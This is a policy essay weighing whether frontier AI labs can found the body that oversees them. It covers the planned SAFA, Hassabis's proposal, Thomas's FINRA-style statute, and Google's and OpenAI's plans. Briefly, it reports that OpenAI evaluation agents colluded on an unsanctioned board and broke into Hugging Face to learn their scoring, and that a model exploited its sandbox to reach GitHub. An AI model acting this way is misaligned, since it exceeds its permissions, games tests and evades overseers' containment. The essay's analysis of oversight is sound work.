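# Can frontier AI developers found the body that will oversee them?

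## What an oversight body needs, and why its founding is a problem

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability. An oversight body for them is an organisation that sets safety rules, checks whether the labs keep them, or penalises breaches. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for their industry (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to open it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

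A founder is a lab that helps create an oversight body and will be subject to it. Whether the body can later stop its founders from doing something they want to do depends first on which tasks it takes on.

### Writing rules, checking them, punishing breaches

Standard-setting means writing the rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC writes much of the technical detail, and its members come largely from industry. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), academics and civil society groups may take part but seldom do, often because they lack resources or do not know they can. The European Commission may issue its own binding specifications only if the committee's process fails.

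Verification means finding out whether companies keep the rules. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to. Under one of them, each company committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Enforcement means imposing consequences on a company that breaks the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

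Different bodies can perform these functions, as in the EU, where industry has the larger part in writing the technical standards and public authorities enforce the law. Some functions can also be missing. The companies that agreed to the White House deadlines must hire their auditors a month before each company's minimum internal standards for technical safety controls fall due, on 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines put dates on a September accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The auditors therefore check compliance with a thin standard, and a breach carries no penalty. An auditor who finds one can tell the company, whose own board committee is supposed to review compliance.

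### Four parts a lab can play

A lab can found an oversight body, fund it, govern it, or be subject to it. The phrase "self-regulation" suggests all four at once, but most proposals for AI do not give labs all four roles.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. The labs would pay for the body and its testing, Fortune (2026) reported. Private companies would also supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent. On paper, the labs would not govern the body they submit to, because its board would consist of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", according to the proposal as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

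Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes a body that labs would govern but would not choose to join (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Congress would make membership compulsory for frontier labs, and each member would hold a seat on the board beside independent directors. A lab can also end up subject to a body that it neither founded nor governs. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected in SAFA's first round of evaluations, yet they could come under its standards once their models pass some threshold of capability, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting.

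People naturally argue most about who governs the body, since board members vote, but a lab that supplies the body's machines and engineers has some hold over it without a vote. Even a board with no lab employees, of the kind Hassabis describes, would run its tests on machines the industry provides and with engineers the industry trained.

### Why a lab would obey

An oversight body needs authority to make frontier labs follow rules they would rather ignore, and that authority can come from roughly four sources.

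The simplest is consent by contract. A lab signs an agreement to follow the rules, admit inspectors and accept penalties. The agreement can be as demanding as the signatories will accept, but it doesn't bind a lab that doesn't sign. Ansari, a computer scientist who surveys technical means of governing AI systems in use, makes the same point about industry self-regulation in general in *Beyond Training* (2026), and lists contract, reputation and pressure between companies as the only things supporting it. According to Thomas, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI was a member of the Frontier Model Forum, a group through which labs coordinate risk management, in April 2026. The Forum had no means of making xAI join. Contracts can also end, and unless the agreement heavily penalizes leaving, a member can comply until the first rule that seriously burdens it and then withdraw.

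A body can also borrow authority from whoever controls something that labs need, and computing power is the usual candidate. Ansari takes up an argument by Heim and colleagues that companies that rent out computing power could record its use, verify claims about it and help enforce rules. Google already does something like this on a small scale. Its cloud platform, Vertex AI, hosts Anthropic models and logs prompts and responses for certain of them for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention practice. Anthropic did not have to join anything for this rule to apply. But Google is itself a frontier lab and a rival of Anthropic. A supplier's conditions also reach only labs that need the supplier. A lab with its own data centres can ignore them, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) on a private machine, where, as Ansari points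 out, there is no shared monitoring at all.

Insurers and customers could play the same part as suppliers of computing power. A large customer might refuse to buy from a lab without a certificate, but this would only matter to labs that sell to such customers, not to one that keeps its most capable model for its own use. The record of insurance is discouraging. Thomas observes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that labs will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they expect to have no money left to pay after one. Cybersecurity insurers improved their clients' habits only after decades of failure, mostly by requiring old precautions such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates. Insurers may be able to root out the worst practices this way, but they seem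 less likely to work out the best practices for a model that nobody has built before.

Relying on reputation requires the least from the labs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sets out terms for a small panel that would read labs' answers about who holds control over them and say publicly whether those answers hold up. The panel would not inspect models or certify safety, and it could not stop a lab. Its only power would be to make public that a lab was going ahead without an answer. A contract binds only the labs that sign it, but a panel like this can name a lab that never joined. However, publicity hurts a lab only if its staff, investors or customers care, and outsiders can judge only what the lab has disclosed. The terms partly allow for this weakness, since the panel would dissolve after two years if no lab or investment fund had taken part.

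That leaves law, which can compel a lab that has refused everything else. Three bills before Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Law has limits too. Under Hassabis's plan, testing could in time become a condition for distributing a model in the United States, so a foreign lab would have to comply or give up the American market. That condition would not reach a lab that does not want the American market, or copies of a model that people abroad have already downloaded. Law is also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

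Some oversight bodies rely on both law and the consent of the firms they oversee. Firms in an industry use a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to make and apply their own rules. In a supervised SRO, a government agency can approve, change or overturn the rules and the penalties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their plan on a supervised SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US securities broker must join, but the body they have planned so far has no government supervisor.

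### The bootstrapping problem

A body that labs found by agreement starts with their consent and perhaps some reputation, but it needs more than that to reach a lab that stays out. This leads to a bootstrapping problem. Labs will submit to a body that can bind their rivals, because otherwise they take on costs and delays that the rivals avoid. Binding those rivals requires power over companies that did not volunteer, which governments grant to bodies that have shown they work. But a body can show that it works only if labs submit to it.

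Some evidence suggests that labs will not hold to safety commitments without assurance that their rivals will do the same. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, under the same pressure, cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. Thomas reads both as a collective action problem, in which each lab would accept a restraint if the others did but none can risk going first. However, these were promises that labs had made alone. They show how a lab acts without assurance about its rivals, but they do not necessarily show that it would submit to oversight if it had that assurance.

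People in government and industry have treated a record of success as a condition for legal power. Hassabis wants labs to submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release, and would make the system mandatory once the evaluations had proved effective, Fortune reported. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further, according to 李. But a legislature with enough votes can give a new body legal power before it has a record. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, was new when it took charge of US markets in 1934, and the bills now in Congress would give a new regulator its powers without waiting for a voluntary scheme to succeed. Congress did not have the votes at the end of September 2026, when Duball described it as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed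 to federal legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes an oversight body for the auditors of AI companies, expects for much the same reason that one with enforcement power may take time to build.

### The people who could build it

Even if the votes were there, a second difficulty would remain, because the companies with the knowledge and money to build an oversight body are the ones it must restrain. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an inspector needs to know about its training data, the methods its developers used and the results of their own tests. Thomas argues that much of this is either secret or in people's heads, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit those people. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise treats salaries above government level as critical for a body that has to compete for talent with such a lucrative industry. The Center for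 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, already does some of this work, but 李 reported that some members of the group planning SAFA doubt it has the resources to keep up as the tests grow more complex.

A body that draws its staff, computers and budget from the labs is open to capture, which means serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bad faith, because testers who came from a lab, and may go back to one, can sincerely come to believe that a reasonable rule is one that labs find easy to follow. Thomas replies that every scheme runs this risk, including the present one, in which technology companies shape AI policy through opaque lobbying. That is a fair defence of having a formal body, but it gives weaker support to the claim that labs should sit on the board.

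The opposite danger is defection, which covers breaking the body's rules, leaving it, or staying out while others bear its burdens. Measures that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. Labs will join more readily if they get votes, can leave easily, and face mild penalties, but those terms make the body easier to capture. If the founders set stricter terms, the body may have fewer members.

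### Where the positions part

The heads of the three labs disagree about how much of this to leave to government. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The wider debate has four main positions.

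Hassabis would found the body now, with voluntary testing, and add legal force once the tests have been shown to work. Thomas thinks that voluntary membership cannot stop a race, and wants a statute, compulsory membership and a government supervisor from the start. Supporters of independent verification organisations want government-licensed bodies that the labs do not run to do the checking. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on such organisations. A fourth group opposes any gatekeeper built by the leading labs, fearing that it will shut out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

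Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a private body should hold over an industry. But much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer. Which labs besides the founders would join, and would they stay once a rule harmed their interests? Who writes the charter, the founding document that fixes membership, votes, funding, powers and exit? How much can inspectors see and penalise if their only authority is the members' consent? If legal power is to come later, who would grant it, and what would lead them to?

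## The case for founding the body now and giving it power later

Demis Hassabis and others argue for starting with voluntary tests and expect the law to make them compulsory later. The plan for SAFA grew out of the proposal Hassabis published in July 2026, but it has since lost the federal oversight he asked for, which makes it harder to defend.

### Hassabis's plan, step by step

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably a few years away. Frontier models already pose problems for cybersecurity, and he thinks biological and nuclear risks may soon follow. He proposes a standards body, modeled on FINRA, that the United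 States would establish and oversee.

The body would first decide which developers it covers by choosing a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and setting a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of the country of origin or whether the model was open. Everything below the threshold, including most work by startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would keep updating the benchmarks as models improved. This seems a better criterion than company size because it is based on the abilities people worry about. Hassabis also expects labs to want the label. He said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That might attract a newcomer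 who wants to be taken seriously, but Google and OpenAI have little need for it.

The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their internal systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Labs would also share each new model for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn's Fortune column *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) gave the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a lab could comply by sharing a model three days before launch.

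Industry would supply most of the money. The essay does not mention board seats for industry, but Hassabis told Axios that industry and government would both be represented on the board, with independents, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), in the majority. The labs would therefore have some votes, but too few to win alone.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. For AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, testers would look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check that a model writes its reasoning in text people can read. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months, because a test that every model passes no longer provides much information.

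At first the body would develop these tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them from the labs to prevent overfitting. A lab that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, which makes a high score poor evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Hassabis gives no date for the switch to secret tests, and until it happens a lab could pass partly because it had helped to write them.

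Hassabis would make passing a condition of entry to the US market once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide this or on what evidence. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, saw the practical sense in starting with voluntary participation but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check that companies met the standards. Hassabis could accept both requests without giving up any other part of his plan.

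The last and most drastic step is a slowdown in development among the frontier labs, which the body could coordinate if the situation became serious enough. This would restrain all the leading companies at once, including in work they had no plans to release, whereas a failed test delays only one model. Hassabis covers this power in part of one sentence and does not explain whether labs would have to obey.

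### How a federal plan became a private one

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published, according to Axios, and he said the administration's response was "very positive". The administration had been embarrassed in June, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

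Kahn lists Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among those who endorsed Hassabis's idea within a week. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The executives gave up nothing by praising the idea, since Hassabis had not yet asked anyone to sign a charter or hand over a model.

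Only anonymous sources have described what happened next inside the government. Some told Bloomberg, whose report Kahn relays, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Others later told The Information that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body and that the draft had stalled. In 李's summary of that report, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan, summarising the same report, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both could be true if the two executives' objections led officials to stop supporting the order. The draft may have been a later version of Bessent's plan, but neither 李 nor Stan connects the two.

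Meanwhile, an incident in July gave the labs a new reason to hurry. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

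The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the break-in as one of two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. The other is that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells such systems, but he does not present the break-in as a rival's mistake. He writes that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

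In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second, which bears most directly on SAFA, was for frontier labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some forms of that coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. The Straits Times reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

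Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that the three were working on one and that the idea came from Hassabis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the confirmation, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

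The political signals that month were mixed. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang called talk of AI destroying humanity unscientific, The Straits Times reported. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan, and he also asked for national and international standards. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

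Hassabis argued in his July essay that developers should voluntarily submit to a body that the federal government would supervise from the start. Participation in SAFA would also be voluntary, but SAFA would lack that supervision. Someone persuaded by the essay could therefore reasonably reject the September plan for SAFA.

### What SAFA would do

OpenAI's 15 September confirmation is on the record. Almost everything more specific about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and later stories mostly repeat what they said.

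On their account, SAFA would support third-party testing before a lab deploys a model, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn labs' existing promises into definite practices, and decide who is qualified to audit models and labs. 李 adds that SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, as Hassabis had proposed. Most of this is setting standards, such as what a proper incident report contains and who may call themselves an auditor, while others would do much of the checking.

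The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. They also had not settled how a company would become a member. In September the labs had a fairly clear list of rules to write, but, as Stan noted, their plans for enforcing them were not public.

The group had also discussed people for the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names four candidates for the senior posts:

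- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture investor

Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not contacted everyone on the list, and some people may already have dropped out. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job. He had left the White House only at the end of June. Constantin (2026) wrote at the time in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan intended to start an outside institution for AI policy.

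The candidates for the senior posts have more experience in government and investment than in testing models. That makes sense for a body that hopes for legal recognition later and needs support from both parties, though it would be an odd choice if the body's only aim were to write good tests.

The reports from late September seem to be the last detailed news of the plan. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had opened, published a charter or appointed a chief executive. The companies were not yet late by their own timetable, but they were already moving more slowly than Hassabis wanted. In July he spoke of "months" and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

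### What the labs already have

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum long before SAFA. It helps labs coordinate risk management and works towards common safety standards. According to 李, SAFA's planners want it to have more power than the Forum to carry out its decisions, and to be able to take a direct part in testing and evaluation. A body like the Forum can help a lab that wants to behave well and know what others do, but it is less useful to a lab that suspects its rivals of cutting corners and wants somebody to check.

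One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry. The undecided questions about SAFA give this doubt some force. Without tests of its own or penalties, SAFA would be much like the Forum, but with a better-known chief executive. Rules for auditors and incident reports would still be an improvement.

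The executives also signed a more modest agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at a meeting with Trump in late September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories were the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. This appears to be the accord to which the White House attached deadlines in December. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, to make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and to empower an internal team to check that its controls work. The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

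That principle is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's, since he wants people outside the company to judge whether a model is safe. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who reportedly helped stop the White House order, signed the pledge, and so did Musk, whose AI company had stayed out of the Forum. The labs have shown that they can get wide agreement on promises that each company checks for itself, but not yet on anything stronger.

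### How well the argument holds up

Supporters of starting now can make a strong case. They argue that dangerous capabilities are arriving faster than new regulators can be set up, and that no binding law is likely soon. They add that most of the people who know how to test for these capabilities work at the labs, which can also pay for the work. In their view, a body that shows its tests work will give lawmakers something to adopt, so even an imperfect start is a step towards binding rules.

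The claim about speed is partly right. In July, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be found in open-source models that no government controls. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take that long to come into effect, so a new agency might barely have opened by then. However, the labs have not been quick either. Months after the essay, the three companies had not settled whether their body would run tests, even though they broadly agree with one another. The government froze Anthropic's models in one night, but it lacked a procedure for deciding when to release them. A standing body that revises its tests every quarter could supply one, which is a better argument for SAFA than speed alone.

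Supporters have good evidence from OpenAI for their argument about expertise. In July the company described an unreleased model that had received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. One instruction was to post it on GitHub, a code-sharing site that the model could not reach from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it got through. Kahn reports that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this sort of risk, and that the company paused deployment while it built new safeguards. An outside tester with a fixed list of short tests would probably have missed it too. The government has also struggled to keep experts. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

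But this argument supports involving people from the labs; it doesn't show that the labs must found the body. SAFA's list of possible advisers includes Barnes, who runs an independent testing organisation, so at least some of the knowledge exists outside the labs. The Hugging Face break-in also exposes a gap in what the labs' experts have proposed, because it happened during a test, and Hassabis's review would begin shortly before release. Amodei comes closer to filling that gap by asking for outsiders to examine training as well as finished models.

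The need for money is only a limited reason to let frontier labs found the body. Hassabis is right that large-scale testing is expensive, and Kahn thinks the White House would like a plan that costs taxpayers nothing. But a government could fund a regulator by charging the labs a fee, without giving them any part in founding it. That would probably require a new law, so the labs' money is decisive only as long as Congress does nothing. A lab that pays voluntarily can also threaten to stop.

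This argument depends heavily on the claim that no law is coming. The evidence for that claim was strong in September. The White House draft had stalled, Trump was calling the warnings hoaxes, and the White House wanted the labs to agree among themselves first. The companies also appear to have turned to a private body as a second choice. In June, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* stated that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules", and the company wanted a stronger CAISI at the centre of the system. This counts only slightly in the labs' favour, because a company risks nothing by asking for a law it does not expect to get, and OpenAI's proposal would also have benefited OpenAI. It would have written several state laws into federal law and then stopped the states from making their own, as the Institute for Security and Technology's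 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

By December the claim was somewhat weaker. Three bills were before Congress, and one of SAFA's founders was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for AI development overall. He describes several voluntary steps by Anthropic as a start on the same framework, so he too would have companies act first and the law follow. But he does not want the voluntary stage to lower the eventual standard. He says that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in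 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The case depends most on the claim that lawmakers will adopt a working model. Even if everything else in the case is true, it follows only that a voluntary body is better than nothing this year, which even many advocates of a statute could accept. To show that founding such a body is a good use of the labs' influence when they could be pressing for a law, supporters need some reason to think that lawmakers will later give it power.

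Supporters of founding the body first also have to explain why the obstacles to a law today would not block it later. If Trump, Meta and Nvidia can stop an executive order in 2026, they can presumably try to stop a compulsory SAFA in 2028. The best reply is that a working body would change the politics. Legislators could look at two years of results instead of guessing what a good test looks like. Member labs already bearing the costs would lobby for their rivals to bear them too. Catching a dangerous model before release would also persuade people whom written arguments could not.

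All of this is plausible, but two years without a visible failure at SAFA could as easily have the opposite effect, because opponents of regulation could say that the voluntary system was working and no law was needed. Bengio's roadmap would help guard against this. Before the first test, the founders could publish what results would count as success and the date on which they would ask Congress to make the tests compulsory. They wouldn't need anyone's permission to do this, but it wasn't among the tasks reported for SAFA in September.

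## The case for a law and a government supervisor from the start

Founders can publish the date when they will ask Congress to make their tests compulsory, but Congress can still refuse. Thomas would start with the law. In April 2026, before the plan for SAFA became public, he proposed a system modeled on FINRA, in which frontier labs write and enforce safety rules for their own industry. A statute would require all of them to join and let a government agency overrule their decisions.

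### Four problems and a proposal

Thomas thinks any regulator of frontier AI has to deal with four problems. The most familiar is racing, in which a careful lab loses customers, and perhaps investors, to rivals that release sooner. He wants membership to be compulsory so that careful labs no longer have that disadvantage.

Insiders hold most of the knowledge needed to judge a model, so Thomas would have labs lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. AI also changes faster than the law. Rules written for GPT-3 would have needed major changes for GPT-4, and a body that can revise its own rules does not have to wait for Congress each time. Finally, no court could undo the worst harms that labs warn of, or make anyone pay for them in full, so a regulator must be able to test a model before release and block it.

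Only the point about insiders' knowledge specifically supports self-regulation. An ordinary government agency could bind every lab and block a release, and it could update its rules without a new act of Congress, though often slowly. If the government could pay what labs pay, it could hire many of the insiders too. Thomas has made a stronger case for having a law than for letting the industry run day-to-day oversight under it.

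Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would create a new supervising agency and decide which companies must join the industry's SRO, using measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency could draw on CAISI's expertise, but it would be separate from CAISI and from older regulators with political baggage. It would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. The labs would fund the Forum through fees and sit on its board beside agency-approved independent directors. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, which he also considers necessary to satisfy constitutional limits on private regulators. The design does not require the Forum specifically, so Congress could recognise SAFA instead.

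### How FINRA works

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A company selling shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker-dealer has no alternative to FINRA. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

Member firms pay almost all of FINRA's costs, and a broker that dislikes a decision can't stop paying and keep trading. Roughly two thirds of FINRA's revenue comes from fees based on firms' gross revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff, and about a quarter comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.2 billion for the year. FINRA must file any new or changed fee with the SEC, and it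 aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve.

FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for public members and one for the chief executive. It can expand to 25 by adding public members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in separate votes for small, mid-size and large firms, and the board appoints the rest of the governors. Public governors may have worked in the industry before, but they can't have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization. The current ones include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC's trading and markets division. The public members are therefore independent in that they have no current stake, but the public has no part in choosing them.

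FINRA drafts its own rules, and the SEC decides whether they stand. For a substantial change, the U.S. Code requires the SEC to take public comments and gives it 45 days from publication, which it can extend by another 45, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must finish the hearing within 180 days of publishing the proposal, under the 2010 version of the code. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to step in. Thomas writes that it can reverse the change, but a Federal Register notice (2021) describes only a power to suspend it temporarily.

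In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms selected by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations into specific concerns. It suspended 235 people and barred 187 from the industry, but suspended only four firms and expelled one. It also imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Representatives of member firms can help decide some disciplinary cases. Anyone who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. The SEC also examines FINRA's own budget, governance and pay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC does this.

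### An AI case in the same system

Thomas sketches how an AI body would handle a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Here is how the case could go, with some details borrowed from FINRA.

The Forum proposes requiring further tests before release for any model that scores above a threshold on a biological-risk benchmark. The agency publishes the proposal, takes comments and approves it within a few months. When researchers later find a better test, the Forum adopts it at once, and the agency has 60 days to object.

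A lab then trains a model that crosses the threshold, and the model does badly in the further tests. The Forum tells the lab to add safeguards and test again before releasing it. But a rival is about to launch its own model, so the lab releases its model without finishing the process. The Forum suspends the model and fines the lab, which appeals within the Forum, then to the agency and then to a court. If the Forum had failed to act, perhaps because its members feared the same treatment, the agency could itself have sued to suspend the model, provided Congress had given it enforcement powers like the SEC's.

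The sequence is much clearer than anything the labs have announced for SAFA, but it leaves hard choices to whoever drafts the statute. Thomas does not say whether a suspension would hold while the lab appealed. If it did not, the lab could keep selling the model for months. If it did, Forum members could keep a competitor off the market for as long as the appeal lasted, so they should have no part in deciding it. A suspension would also come too late for an open-weight model, because people would already have copies. For those models, the power to block a release matters far more than any penalty afterwards.

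### What Google and OpenAI asked for

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), which links to Thomas's article, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. The supervisor could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, whereas Thomas wants a new agency. A company that developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations (arithmetic steps), until a test of dangerous capabilities replaced that threshold.

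This resembles compulsory membership, but Google is vague about what members would have to do. Each lab would publish its own safety framework and, before a major release, attest to FARO that it had followed that framework. Until FARO had national benchmarks, labs "could" hire auditors to check once a year whether they had kept to their own frameworks. Labs might have to submit models for audits against common standards, but only later. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's summary of the plan, calls the audits "voluntary". Google also wants FARO to enforce its standards but lists no penalties, while Thomas would allow fines, suspensions and, in extreme cases, a ban on operating. Google's plan would have a government supervisor from the start, but that supervisor might have little to supervise for some time.

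OpenAI wanted a government evaluator and no industry-run regulator. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require labs to submit the most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. A lab could launch a model despite a bad result if it disclosed the findings and explained its response. It could also launch without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

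OpenAI's plan therefore makes the test compulsory but leaves the decision to the lab. Khan's critique of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that with such a deadline, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Publishing a bad result would put some pressure on a lab but do little to reduce racing, because a lab that expects its rival to launch next week would still have the same reason to hurry.

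The three proposals also differ on state law. Thomas sees a single national standard as part of a bargain in which the industry accepts binding rules in exchange for relief from differing state requirements. Google says only that the federal government should lead on national security, and notes that it has supported some state laws. OpenAI proposes that Congress override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could do this before CAISI's methods and standards exist. California's SB 53, already in force, could then lose its effect before a working replacement existed. The same danger would arise under Thomas's plan if the statute displaced state laws on the day it created the agency. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until the agency had approved the first set of rules.

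### Brokers and AI labs

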